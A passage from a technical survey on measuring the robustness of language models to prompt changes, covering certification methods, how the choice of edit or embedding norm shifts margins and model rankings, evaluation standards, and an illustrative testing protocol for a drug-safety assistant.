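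*CluCERT* (2025) gives a smoothing certificate for language models that focuses on synonym substitution. It filters the input first and calculates the radius on what remains, so the result isn't directly comparable with a radius for the full prompt.

Other researchers no longer try to cover every variant. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that proofs based on a model's weights do not scale to modern language models, lose precision, and are impossible for outsiders when the weights are secret. Their system lets a tester describe a distribution of prompts, draws independent samples from it, and bounds the probability that the model behaves well. They found, with 95% confidence, that Qwen3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under one adversarial distribution.

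*BEAVER* (2025) combines the two approaches. It computes a deterministic result for each of 300 sampled prompts and uses statistics only to generalize from them to the whole distribution. It found that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in a privacy test were risky for each of five models, again with 95% confidence. Researchers call such results certificates, but the results only bound a model's failure rate and can't rule out a failure on a particular variant.

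Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, certify individual prompts against random changes. A prompt qualifies if the correct answer's lead is large compared with the effect of the changes. In a simple form, if C is the size of the average shift in a score and V is the variance of the shift, then the score moves by less than

C + √(V/φ)

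for all but a share φ of the random changes. With invented values of 0.5 for C, 0.16 for V and 0.1 for φ, the limit is 0.5 + √1.6, or about 1.76. If the score is the correct answer's lead over its nearest rival, a lead of 2 qualifies and a lead of 1.5 does not.

They tested three open models on classification tasks where the first token of the reply is the answer. One set of changes altered the template's formatting. The other added keyboard typos, invisible characters, lookalike letters and markup. The table shows the share of prompts that qualified with φ at 0.1, before and after a correction that subtracts the predicted shift from the model's scores:

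| Model | Formatting, before | Formatting, after | Typos and similar, before | Typos and similar, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9% | 17.4% | 20.7% | 29.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.9% | 36.4% | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.4% | 55.7% | 32.4% | 63.8% |

The correction usually lowered accuracy on unaltered prompts. Accuracy on random variants of the certified prompts was close to 100%, well above the certified minimum of 90%, so many of the prompts that were not certified may also be robust.

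For a single prompt, plain sampling can support a stricter claim. If 300 sampled variants all pass, that limits the failure rate to about 1%. The theory is more useful for new prompts from the same source, for which Zhou and colleagues also derive guarantees. These were weak without the correction, which raised the guaranteed performance of Qwen3 8B under formatting changes from 2.0% to 37.9%.

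## How the choice of norm changes the measured margin

Suppose a model answers variants A and C of the drug question correctly and fails on variant B. The model stays the same in every row of this table, but the margin depends on the test:

| Test | Nearest failure | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| Word edits, original answer expected for every variant | A, "unsafe" | 1 word |
| Word edits, invalid variants removed | B | 8 words |
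| Character edits, invalid variants removed | B | 27 characters |
| Paraphrase equivalence, lenient judge | B | 0 |
| Paraphrase equivalence, strict judge | none | infinite |

The first row counts a correct answer as a failure. Removing A raises the margin from 1 word to at most 8. Under paraphrase equivalence, the result depends on how strict the judge is. The model fails if the judge accepts B as a paraphrase, but passes if the judge rejects B, because only C is left.

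A second model answers B correctly and fails on C. Its margin is 1 word, so by edit distance it is far more fragile than the model above. Under a lenient paraphrase judge, both models have a margin of zero, because "teh" doesn't change the request. If the tester generates only rewordings and no typos, the second model scores better. The norm can therefore change the ranking of two models as well as their scores.

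### One attack under two sets of constraints

Morris and colleagues measured how much the rules of a test matter by tightening the rules of the synonym attack TextFooler while keeping its search for harmful replacements the same. TextFooler accepts a replacement if the embeddings of the old and new words have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. The stricter version, TFAdjusted, requires 0.9 for the words and 0.98 for the embeddings of the whole texts. It also rejects any change in which a grammar checker finds a new error.

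The researchers asked people to compare pairs of words, and then pairs of passages, and set the two thresholds at the levels where raters on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. Ten raters judged each pair of passages on a five-point scale, and typically only five or six of them gave the same answer.

With the search held fixed, the attack's success rate against BERT on film-review sentences fell from 91.1% to 10.6%. Another table in the same paper puts the original rate at 86.6%, so the fall was at least 76 points. That table also covers four other datasets, two of which ask whether one sentence follows from another:

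| Dataset | Success, original rules | Success, stricter rules | Meaning kept (1 to 5), original | Meaning kept, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI (entailment) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

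On this scale, 3 means "not sure" and 4 means "agree". The altered texts were also harder to spot under the stricter rules. Raters could tell them from genuine film-review sentences 58.8% of the time, compared with 69.2% under the original rules and 50% by guessing.

A reader would conclude from the original rate alone that BERT almost always breaks under synonym substitution, but from the stricter rate alone that it is fairly robust. The human ratings support the stricter, lower rate. In one sample sentence, TextFooler changed the description of a film from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and BERT switched from negative to positive, which is reasonable given the new wording.

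But the 10.6% rate misses some valid failures, because tightening a constraint removes valid variants along with invalid ones. TextFooler also fooled BERT by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which looks like a fair substitution, but the stricter rules blocked every attack on that sentence. The share of sentences with at least one valid failing variant could therefore be well above 10.6%.

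Morris and colleagues then removed the new constraints one at a time to find out which of them mattered:

| Constraint removed | Film-review sentences | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 13.9% | 5.3% |
| Grammar check | 11.6% | 15.0% | 5.8% |
| Similarity of the whole texts | 28.7% | 45.0% | 22.9% |
| Similarity of the swapped words | 52.9% | 87.1% | 74.6% |

The threshold for single words accounted for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the success rate on IMDB returned to about its original level, even though the 0.98 threshold for whole texts still applied. IMDB reviews are long, and whole-text distances are a weak constraint on long texts. Whether a cosine threshold applies to words or whole texts is therefore more important than its value, and a report that gives only the value is incomplete.

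The experiment also corrected the record on an apparent advance. TextFooler's inventors had reported higher success rates than those of an older attack, GeneticAttack, which suggested a better search. But GeneticAttack required a word similarity of 0.75, not 0.5. When both searches had to follow the same rules, the older one did slightly better:

| Rules | TextFooler's search | GeneticAttack's search |
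|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Stricter | 10.6% | 12.0% |

Under the stricter rules, TextFooler's search needs 27 queries to the model per text, compared with about 4,400 for the other search. But switching the search changed the success rate by only 1 to 4 points, compared with about 80 for switching the rules.

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on recent language models. The closest evidence comes from Faghih and colleagues, whose stricter paraphrase judge removed at most half of any model's apparent failures. That suggests the rules still matter, though much less than for TextFooler.

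### Why radii do not convert

A certified radius of 2 means different things under different norms, and a tester can convert between norms only in some directions. For example, every text within two word substitutions of the original is also within two word-level Levenshtein edits, so a Levenshtein certificate of radius 2 also guarantees a Hamming radius of 2. A Hamming certificate does not guarantee the same Levenshtein radius. Moving "List" from the start of the drug question to the end takes two Levenshtein edits, a deletion and an insertion, but it changes the word at all eight positions, so even a Hamming certificate of radius 7 would not cover it.

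A certificate for word edits also converts into one for character edits, but not the reverse. One character edit changes at most two words, as when deleting a space joins them, so a certificate for six word edits covers any three character edits. A certificate for six character edits leaves out many single-word replacements because they take more than six character edits.

Huang and colleagues faced this problem when they compared CERT-ED with an older method called RanMASK, which certifies only substitutions. They counted the texts that each certificate covers, a number they call the certified cardinality. For a text of n words and a vocabulary of V words, the number of texts with exactly r substitutions is

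C(n, r) × (V − 1)^r,

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r positions out of n. With 38 words, 2 substitutions and a vocabulary of 50,265, this gives

703 × 50,264² ≈ 1.78 × 10¹², or about 10^12.25.

Texts with one substitution or none add fewer than 2 million, so this term is practically the whole count. The results for three of the five datasets were:

| Dataset | RanMASK, median radius | RanMASK, median count | CERT-ED, median radius | CERT-ED, median count |
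|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 2 | 10^12.25 | 2 | 10^12.65 |
| LUN | 6 | 10^34.51 | 6 | 10^37.94 |
| SatNews | 7 | 10^47.09 | 8 | 10^54.76 |

On AG-News the two methods have the same median radius, but CERT-ED covers about 2.5 times as many texts because it also allows insertions and deletions. CERT-ED's counts of covered texts are lower bounds, typically about a tenth of the true number.

Counting puts both certificates on one scale, but it exaggerates small differences. On SatNews, CERT-ED's count is about 47 million times RanMASK's. For texts of that length, one extra substitution multiplies the count by about 2.4 million, so most of the factor comes from a single edit. The count also grows with text length and vocabulary size, so comparing it across datasets is misleading.

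### An embedding certificate with an edit radius of zero

Huang and colleagues left another method, Text-CRS, out of their experiments because its certificates convert to an edit radius of zero. Text-CRS also claims to cover deletions and insertions, but it describes them as changes to a fixed-length row of word embeddings, with blanks in the unused positions. Its certificate for deletions limits both the number of embeddings that may change and the total distance, in positions, that the embeddings may move.

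Suppose the drug question fills eight positions and someone deletes "List". Text-CRS treats this as turning the embedding of "List" into a blank and moving it from the first position to the last, a distance of seven. The other seven words each move one place left, which brings the total to 14. But even when the classifier is completely confident, Text-CRS can't certify a total movement greater than the number of positions, which here is eight.

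In general, deleting r words from the start of a text that fills n positions requires a total movement of

2r(n − r),

as long as r is at most half of n. For one word this is 2(n − 1), which is greater than n whenever the text has more than two words. So for any longer text, the certificate does not cover every single deletion, and the edit radius is zero. Insertions cause the same problem, and an inserted word can also change an embedding by more than the certificate allows.

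Text-CRS can still give a guarantee in its own norm when its edit radius is zero. Its certificates cover small reorderings, and they can cover a deletion near the end of a text, which moves few words. But an edit radius has to hold wherever the edit falls, so one uncovered deletion at the start reduces it to zero.

### What a count leaves out

Certified cardinality counts every text equally. A 38-word text has about 1.91 million substitutions, 1.96 million insertions and at most 38 deletions within one edit. A certificate could therefore leave out every deletion, including the deletion of the word "not", and lose only about a thousandth of a percent of its count.

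The eight-word drug question has 402,112 variants with one substituted word. Almost all are nonsense, such as "List the drugs that are carburettor in pregnancy". Variant A is also in this set, though the output should change for it. Variant B is not, and a certificate would need a radius of at least eight words to cover it.

Counting only the texts that users are likely to write would be more useful. Casadio and colleagues came close to this by measuring what share of their generated variants fell inside each certified region. That share depends on how they generated the variants, but it does measure coverage of texts a user might type.

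### Different changes to the same model

A tester can also apply several kinds of change to one model and see which does the most harm, instead of comparing guarantees. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews several early results, some of which showed large effects. In 2024, Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting, such as separators, capitals and spacing, and found that accuracy differed by up to 76 points between equivalent formats. The same year, Cao and colleagues compared equivalent prompts in the RobustAlpacaEval benchmark. The best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B were 45.48 points apart, and the worst scored 9.38%.

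These two numbers don't show that formatting matters more than wording. They come from different models and tasks, and the gap between the best and worst scores grows as the tester tries more prompts. The scoring rule may also have inflated both numbers, as it did for other models of that generation.

A fair comparison needs equal amounts of each kind of change, but what counts as equal depends on the norm. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* matched typos and spoken fillers by the share of words affected, so the two differ widely in the number of characters changed. Paraphrases are even harder to measure. Tran suggests translating a prompt into another language and back, using a more distant language for a stronger rewording. This ranks paraphrases by strength but provides no unit for measuring it.

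Embedding distance allows different kinds of rewrite to be compared in a common unit, but it can rank typos as a larger change than added vagueness. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 12,000 instructions in five ways, twice each. Prompts with typos and irregular spacing were the farthest from the originals, at an average distance of about 0.36, and paraphrases were in the middle. Prompts that Gemini had made vaguer, with words such as "roughly" and conditional clauses, were the nearest, at about 0.07.

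At 0.2, the top of Maloyan's typical range, an embedding budget would therefore tend to exclude the typos and admit the vague prompts. For most purposes it should do the opposite, because a user who mistypes a question still wants the same answer, whereas one who writes "List roughly the drugs that might be safe in pregnancy" is asking for a looser one.

The order can vary, however. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) tested systems that look up documents before answering, and found that queries with 10% typos and queries in a more formal tone were among the closest to the originals. Either the amount of noise or the choice of encoder could explain the difference.

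The harm done by each kind of change also depends on how developers trained the model. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* fine-tuned the same small model, BART, in three ways to summarise news articles, and then altered the articles. The table gives the change in ROUGE-L, a score for overlap with a reference summary, relative to the score for the unaltered articles:

| Fine-tuning method | Typos and deleted words | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
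|---|---|---|---|
| R3F | 3.2% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| SMART | 1.1% | 0.04% | 2.6% |
| S²R², the paper's own | 3.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

Paraphrase had the largest effect after two of the methods and the smallest after the third. But when the researchers compared the summaries with each other instead of with the reference, paraphrase caused by far the largest change in meaning for the S²R² model too, at 0.38 compared with 0.05 for typos (0 means no change). A paraphrased article can lead to a different summary that overlaps with the reference just as much. So the ranking of the perturbations depends on whether the tester is checking for an equally good output or the same output.

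Two studies disagree on whether changing words or changing sentence structure harms model performance more. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 models and found that vocabulary changes significantly lowered the scores of nearly all of them on every benchmark. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, reports that models usually handled synonyms in medical exam questions but often failed when the sentence structure changed.

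Alkaeed's evidence is weaker because the models are older and some of the substitutions are faulty. One replaces "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument for doing it. The margin also depends on the definition of failure. In another example, after a change of vocabulary, the model still diagnosed a lung disease correctly but used the wrong field names in its JSON reply. This variant lies within the margin if the tester checks only the diagnosis, but it is a failure if other software has to read the reply.

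Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, define sensitivity even more strictly. They calculate how much each combination of words in a question contributes to the model's confidence in the right answer, and compare these contributions under two equivalent templates. In one case, the model's answer went from right to wrong when "Answers" in the template was changed to "ANSWERS", which is six character edits or one word edit and doesn't change the meaning.

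Even when the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important contributions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. A margin based on these contributions would therefore be much smaller than one based on answers. The smaller margin may help researchers find the causes of a failure, but a user who receives the right answer has no reason to count a change in the contributions as a failure.

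### Whether rankings of models survive

The choice of norm can matter even to the many people who use benchmarks only to choose between models, because a given kind of change may not lower every model's score equally. Sadrieh cites a 2024 study in which Mizrahi and colleagues evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks with many paraphrased instructions and found that the wording changed the models' ranking as well as their scores.

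Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) report more reassuring results in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They had GPT-4o mini paraphrase almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, five times each, and tested 34 models on the paraphrases. Accuracy fell significantly, but the models' ranking stayed relatively stable.

The choice of models made a stable ranking likely. Their average accuracy on the original questions ranged from 24% to 87%, and paraphrasing would have to lower accuracy drastically to move a model from the top to the bottom. The six weakest models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, all close to the 25% expected from guessing. They may have been choosing the same option every time, in which case no paraphrase could affect them. The second- to fifth-best models were only about one point apart, and a user choosing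 between them needs to know whether their order holds under paraphrasing.

Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the task, which might explain part of the loss of accuracy. GPT-4o mini was instructed to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". In HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, the question is an unfinished passage and the options are possible endings, so completing the passage could leave nothing for the right option to add.

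Other results are less stable and vary with the benchmark and the type of change. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, the ranking of the 23 models hardly changed on MMLU. On SQuAD, a reading test, vocabulary changes moved GPT-4.1 Nano from 8th to 12th place, and changes in sentence structure moved GPT-OSS-120B from 14th to 9th.

Romanou and colleagues compared the rankings of six open models before and after each type of prompt change. The lowest rank correlations, 0.63 to 0.67, came from padding the prompt with quotation marks and newlines. Worked examples in the prompt raised the correlation to 0.73. Padding doesn't change the words of the question, so a tester who tried only paraphrases would miss the change that reordered these models most.

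Rankings can also depend on the wording of the grading instructions. Subasic and colleagues reworded a judge model's prompt and compared how it ranked four models. The ranking stayed the same on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, but on SQuAD v2 the rankings under different wordings had an average Kendall's tau of only 0.18. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so on average about 41% of the pairs switched places. GPT-4o ranged from 1st to 3rd and Qwen3.6 Plus from 1st to 4th. With only four models, a few close scores can produce many reversals.

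Developers can exploit this instability. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied encoders that receive an instruction along with the text, on a public leaderboard that lets developers supply their own instructions. When bge-large used its best instruction and the other encoders kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. The researchers could put any of the encoders first, including the one that normally came last, by giving it its best instruction and the others their worst.

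The gaps between models' original scores explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Two models change places when the higher-scoring one loses more points than the other and the difference between their losses is larger than the original gap. If one model scores 86% and another 84%, losses of 5 and 2 points reverse their order, but the same losses would not reorder models that start 20 points apart. The choice of norm therefore often changes the ranking of models with similar scores, but rarely that of models with very different scores.

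Sadrieh's own experiments help explain why averages can stay steady while individual answers change. Across four models, 54% of the variation in results for individual examples came from how particular wordings combined with particular examples. A wording that helped with one question hurt with another, and none was consistently best. Many of these effects cancel out over thousands of questions, but a robustness margin is defined for a single prompt, so they don't average out there.

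A stable ranking by accuracy also doesn't show that a ranking by robustness would be stable. In Lunardi and colleagues' study, a strong model could lose more than a weak one and still finish ahead. The older results of Moradi and Samwald separate the two. They tested four models on sorting questions by type, and these are the scores (F1, out of 100) on unaltered questions and after three kinds of change:

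| Model | Unaltered | One letter inserted | Synonyms | Words reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 93.1 | 79.2 | 73.2 | 78.5 |
| XLNet | 92.0 | 78.1 | 72.7 | 83.1 |
| BERT | 90.4 | 77.4 | 65.7 | 74.5 |
| ELMo | 84.8 | 80.4 | 75.1 | 62.9 |

ELMo scored lowest of the four models on unaltered questions but highest after a letter was inserted. The inserted letter lowered its score by 4.4 points, compared with 13 or more for each of the others. Reordering the words lowered ELMo's score by 21.9 points and XLNet's by only 8.9. ELMo would therefore fall from first to last of the four if robustness were measured by word order instead of typing errors. The models' designs probably explain both results. ELMo builds its representation of each word from the characters, so a misspelt word still resembles the original, and XLNet was trained to predict words in many different orders.

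## Writing the norm into a measurement protocol

If the choice of norm can change which of two models ranks higher, a tester who picks the norm after seeing the results can determine which one wins. Before running any model, the tester should therefore write a protocol that lists every setting that could change the result. A second tester can then repeat the test or tell whether two margins are comparable.

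*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as preregistration, in which evaluators document, review and approve the experiments, and even draft the report, before they start work with the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national AI institutes, wrote the document for outside evaluators.

Plans may change, but the changes should be on record. Koomullil registered hypotheses for four pilot studies and documented how one study's hypotheses changed between versions 3 and 5 of its protocol. All six hypotheses passed in version 5. This is weaker evidence than if they had passed in the first version, and readers can judge this only because the revisions are public.

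### What official documents ask for

Official documents call for testers to describe the changes they test, but mostly let them choose the norm for text. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), on mathematical proofs of robustness, requires the tester to describe the possible inputs by clearly defined attributes. For text, its examples are the words in a sentence and the maximum sentence length. It recommends bounding these attributes, but its rules on this point don't specify a distance between texts.

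The standard allows a comparison between two models only if they perform the same task and the tester checks the same property over the same set of inputs. A tester therefore can't rank two models by comparing one model's result for two character edits with the other's result for paraphrases.

A draft of the next part, 24029-3, covers statistical tests. ISO/IEC (2025) asks testers to describe and justify the type and intensity of the perturbations, and requires them to set a pass threshold before the test begins. The draft's examples for text include swapping neighbouring characters and adding a random web address, but it gives no size for either. For attacks, it suggests measuring errors under a "fixed maximum input perturbation" but doesn't specify a unit for text. By June 2026, voting on the draft had closed, but ISO/IEC still listed it as under development.

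IEEE 3168-2024 comes closest to a norm for text because it deals specifically with language services. It sorts perturbations into categories, with test cases and metrics (IEEE, 2024). According to IEEE's summary, the categories include accidental deletion, addition or repetition of characters or words. The summary gives no perturbation sizes, and a category alone doesn't set one, since "deletion of characters" covers both one missing letter and twenty.

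In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices. The draft focuses on what models can do, but NIST notes that many of the practices also apply to robustness. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to add systematic tests with reworded prompts. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces another draft, which gives organisations a method for building their own assessments.

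Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires robustness but, as Tamponi and colleagues noted, sets no metrics or thresholds. According to the International Network, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Nobody can reproduce a robustness test without knowing its norm, so the code indirectly requires testers to state it.

### Settings to fix before the first run

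For edit distance, the protocol needs these settings:

| Setting | What can go wrong if it stays open |
|---|---|
| Unit | "Two edits" can mean two wrong letters or two wrong words |
| Tokenizer and version, if the unit is tokens | An update can change how many tokens the same typo affects |
| Unicode normalisation | Replacing "é" with "a" takes one edit if "é" is a single character, but two if it is "e" plus an accent |
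| Operations | "Teh" fits a budget of one edit only if a swap counts as one |
| Length scaling and rounding | 5% of 42 characters is 2.1, which one tester rounds to 2 edits and another to 3 |

Embedding distance needs more detail, because a threshold is meaningless without the procedure that produced the vectors:

| Setting | What can go wrong if it stays open |
|---|---|
| Encoder and version | The same threshold can be strict with one encoder and lenient with another |
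| Pooling, the method of combining token vectors into one | Two methods can give the same sentence almost unrelated vectors |
| Text to embed | A reversal barely registers if the tester embeds a long prompt instead of the question alone |
| Distance formula | The same number can stand for very different limits |
| Threshold and how the tester set it | The tester can adjust it until the result looks right |

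To avoid the last problem, the tester should set the threshold on different questions from those in the final test. The International Network describes using the same questions for both as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in adjusting an evaluation. As a starting point, it suggests a handful of questions for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final result. A large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning, because the number of questions matters rather than the percentage.

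For paraphrases, the settings describe how the tester built the set:

| Setting | What can go wrong if it stays open |
|---|---|
| Generator, version and instructions | Another model may write easier or stranger rewordings |
| Filters and their thresholds | A stricter filter can remove a whole type of rewording |
| Judge model and exact instructions | Changing one phrase can make the judge reject several times as many paraphrases |
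| Number kept per question | Strict accuracy falls as the number rises |
| Rule for questions with too few rewordings | Dropping them quietly removes the questions that are hardest to reword |

Even a full description may not be enough to recreate the set, because a company can withdraw or update the generator. The tester should therefore save the finished list of variants and use it for every model. Publishing the list makes the test easy to repeat, but developers may then train future models on it. A compromise is to publish the procedure and a random sample, and let reviewers see the rest in private.

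The remaining settings apply under any norm:

| Setting | What can go wrong if it stays open |
|---|---|
| Part of the prompt that may change | A budget for the whole prompt can be large enough to replace the question |
| Budgets | The tester can report only the most flattering one |
| Search method and effort | A weak search makes the model look strong |
| Validity check | Correct answers to questions with a new meaning count as failures |
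| Scoring rule | Correct answers in unexpected words count as failures |
| Model version, provider and decoding settings | Two tests of "the same model" may run different systems |

The search method belongs on the list because the success rate depends on the attack as well as the model. Maloyan shows that, for tasks with a fixed set of answers, attack success rate is a sound estimate of vulnerability only for a fixed family of attacks. Under his assumptions, one minus the success rate is an upper limit on robustness, so the model may be less robust than this figure.

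The International Network asks evaluators to record the amount of reasoning, the provider and decoding settings such as temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks each token. The provider matters because providers may run the same model at different numerical precision or with different limits on prompt length. The network also lets evaluators tune the prompt for each model when they want to measure the best it can do. In a robustness test, this tuning has to end before evaluators see results on changed prompts. Otherwise they may pick an original prompt whose variants happen to do well.

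The scoring rule should include the formula and specify whether higher scores are better. In August 2025, IBM's *Natural Robustness metric* defined the score as the share of perturbations that changed the response, but described a score near 1 as robust. By that formula, a model that never changes its answer scores 0. Testing a formula on an extreme case like this quickly catches such mistakes.

### Combining norms in one rule

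A tester who wants small edits that don't change the request needs an edit limit and a meaning check together. If k is the edit limit and m(x, x′) is the verdict of the meaning check, the perturbation set is

B(x, k) = { x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ k and m(x, x′) = yes }.

With k at two characters, only variant C of the drug question qualifies. Variant A is close enough but reverses the meaning, and variant B is 27 edits away. If a tester reads the rule's "and" as "or", A also qualifies, and so does B if the judge is lenient. The margin is still a number of edits, and the meaning check only accepts or rejects variants.

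The protocol should declare the edit limit and the requirement to preserve meaning as one rule, because the failure rate under both can't be calculated from separate results for each. Suppose 100 variants lie within the edit limit. The model fails on 20 of them, and 10 of the 100 change the meaning. If the model fails on all 10 of those, it fails on 10 of the 90 valid variants, or 11%. If it fails on none of them, it fails on 20 of the 90, or 22%. A reader given only the 20% failure rate and the 10% share of changed meanings can't tell which is correct.

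Declaring a single rule in advance also limits the tester's freedom to choose a favorable one. Three edit limits and three versions of the judge's instructions make nine possible rules, and a tester who chooses among them after running the tests can report whichever gives the best result.

### Reporting several budgets

One budget can give a misleading comparison. These invented figures show the share of questions that two models answer correctly on every valid variant that a search tried:

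| Character edits allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 92% | 90% | 85% | 68% | 40% |
| Model N | 87% | 86% | 84% | 79% | 70% |

Model M is ahead up to two edits and model N from four edits on, so a tester who reports only one budget can make either model look better. The curve also shows how the margins vary. Model M loses 17 points between two and four edits, so for 17% of the questions the nearest failure found was three or four edits away.

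The budgets should start at a change users make every day and end well beyond the largest change the claim covers, so that readers can see where performance drops. The ranges in Maloyan's thesis, 1 to 10 token edits and cosine distances of 0.05 to 0.2, are one author's convention and won't suit every test. Ten token edits can replace the entire drug question but would hardly alter a long leaflet.

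A tester should also repeat part of the test under a second norm. If the conclusion differs, the original conclusion applies only to the kind of change that the first norm measures, and the report should name that kind.

### Measuring the model's own randomness

A model can answer the same prompt correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The International Network warns that this happens even at temperature zero, partly because providers process requests in batches. Princeton University researchers tested 14 models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and ran each task five times. The same agent often produced different outcomes under identical conditions.

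Suppose a model answers each question correctly on 90% of runs. If the tester runs the original once and a variant once, the chance that one is right and the other wrong is

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%,

even if the change in wording has no effect. The tester therefore needs repeated runs of the unchanged prompt as a baseline.

Randomness distorts a search even more. If a model fails on 2% of runs regardless of wording, a search that tries 100 variants will find at least one failure 87% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). To avoid this, the tester can rerun each failing variant five times and count it only if the model fails on at least three of the reruns. At the same 2% rate, a harmless variant would meet that threshold less than once in 10,000 tries.

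Repeated runs also show whether a model fails on the same tasks every time or on different tasks each time. Princeton University points out that two models with equal accuracy can differ in this way. Only consistent failures on the same tasks let a developer find and fix the cause. For larger studies, NIST's report AI 800-3 describes a statistical model, tested on 22 language models, that divides the variation in benchmark results among its sources. A tester could include prompt wording as one of those sources.

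### A protocol for a medical assistant

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers questions about drug safety, and wants to know whether typing slips make it unreliable. The protocol could read as follows:

| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| Claim to test | Two typing slips in a question rarely cost a correct answer |
| Pass rule | At two edits, the 95% interval for the excess loss lies entirely below 5 percentage points |
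| System | Release 3.2, with the provider, temperature, reasoning and document search of the live service |
| Questions | 400 real questions of 30 to 120 characters, none of them used to set up the test |
| Part that may change | The user's question only |
| Main norm | Levenshtein distance with swaps, in characters after NFC normalisation, with no length scaling |
| Allowed edits | Neighbouring key, missing letter, doubled letter, swapped letters; no edits to digits |
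| Distances | Exactly 1, 2, 4 and 8 edits |
| Sampling | One random variant per question at each distance, from a recorded random seed |
| Validity check | Two pharmacists compare each variant with its original, without seeing any replies; if either thinks the right response has changed, the tester draws a new variant |
| Runs | Five per variant; ten per unchanged question, in two batches of five |
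| Scoring | A judge model compares the reply with a pharmacist's list of drugs, in any order and under any accepted name; a missing or wrong drug makes the reply wrong |
| Check on scoring | Pharmacists regrade 200 replies, in mixed order |
| Lost question | The assistant is right on at least three of five runs in the first unchanged batch, but on at most two of five in the batch under comparison |
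| Second norm | Paraphrase equivalence, with one rewording per question; one model writes it, another judges it, and the pharmacists confirm it |

The pharmacists' check matters even for typos, because some, such as "hypetension", could mean either "hypertension" or "hypotension". The tester measures each variant's distance after making all its typos, because a second typo can undo the first.

In these invented results, the assistant answered 368 of the 400 questions correctly in the first unchanged batch. In the second unchanged batch, it lost 6 of the 368 through randomness alone. To compare a set of variants with this baseline, the tester counts the questions lost only on the variants, b, and those lost only on the unchanged repeat, c. With n questions, the excess loss and its approximate 95% interval are

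(b − c)/n ± 1.96 √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n.

| Edits | Questions lost | b | c | Excess loss in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0.5 (−1.0 to 2.0) |
| 2 | 13 | 9 | 2 | 1.9 (0.1 to 3.7) |
| 4 | 27 | 22 | 1 | 5.7 (3.2 to 8.2) |
| 8 | 61 | 56 | 1 | 14.9 (11.2 to 18.7) |

The assistant passes because the upper end of the interval at two edits is 3.7 points. The pharmacists agreed with the judge on 196 of the 200 replies they regraded. Since the same judge scored every batch, errors unrelated to typos should largely cancel out in the excess loss.

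The second norm gave a worse result. For 16 of the 368 questions, no rewording passed the checks. Of the other 352, the assistant lost 31 when the question was reworded, compared with 6 on the unchanged repeat. The excess loss was 7.1 points, with an interval of 4.3 to 9.9. The company can therefore claim this much:

> On drug-safety questions of 30 to 120 characters, two random typos outside numbers cause release 3.2 to miss about 1.9% of the questions it otherwise answers correctly (95% interval 0.1% to 3.7%), on top of those it misses through normal variation between runs.

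The results don't show that the assistant copes with however users phrase a question, because the rewordings did more harm than four typing slips. They also don't give a robustness margin, because the tester drew the variants at random.

### Two faulty reports

The first invented report comes from a developer who searched for failures within a limit on token edits:

> Every variant passed our meaning check. Accuracy under attack was 84% within one edit, 79% within two and 86% within four.

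A reviewer can reject the last figure without rerunning anything. Any failure within two edits is also a failure within four, so accuracy under attack can't rise with the budget, and the true figure within four edits is at most 79%.

The likely cause is that the program had the same number of tries at each budget, while the number of possible variants grew enormously. The reviewer should check the limit on tries and how many searches ran out of time, and ask the developer to carry failures found at smaller budgets over to larger ones. The report also doesn't name the tokenizer, so nobody else can reconstruct which changes "four edits" allowed.

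The second report compares two releases of an assistant:

> On rewordings within an embedding distance of 0.2, the old release fell from 92% to 81%, and the new release only from 92% to 90%.

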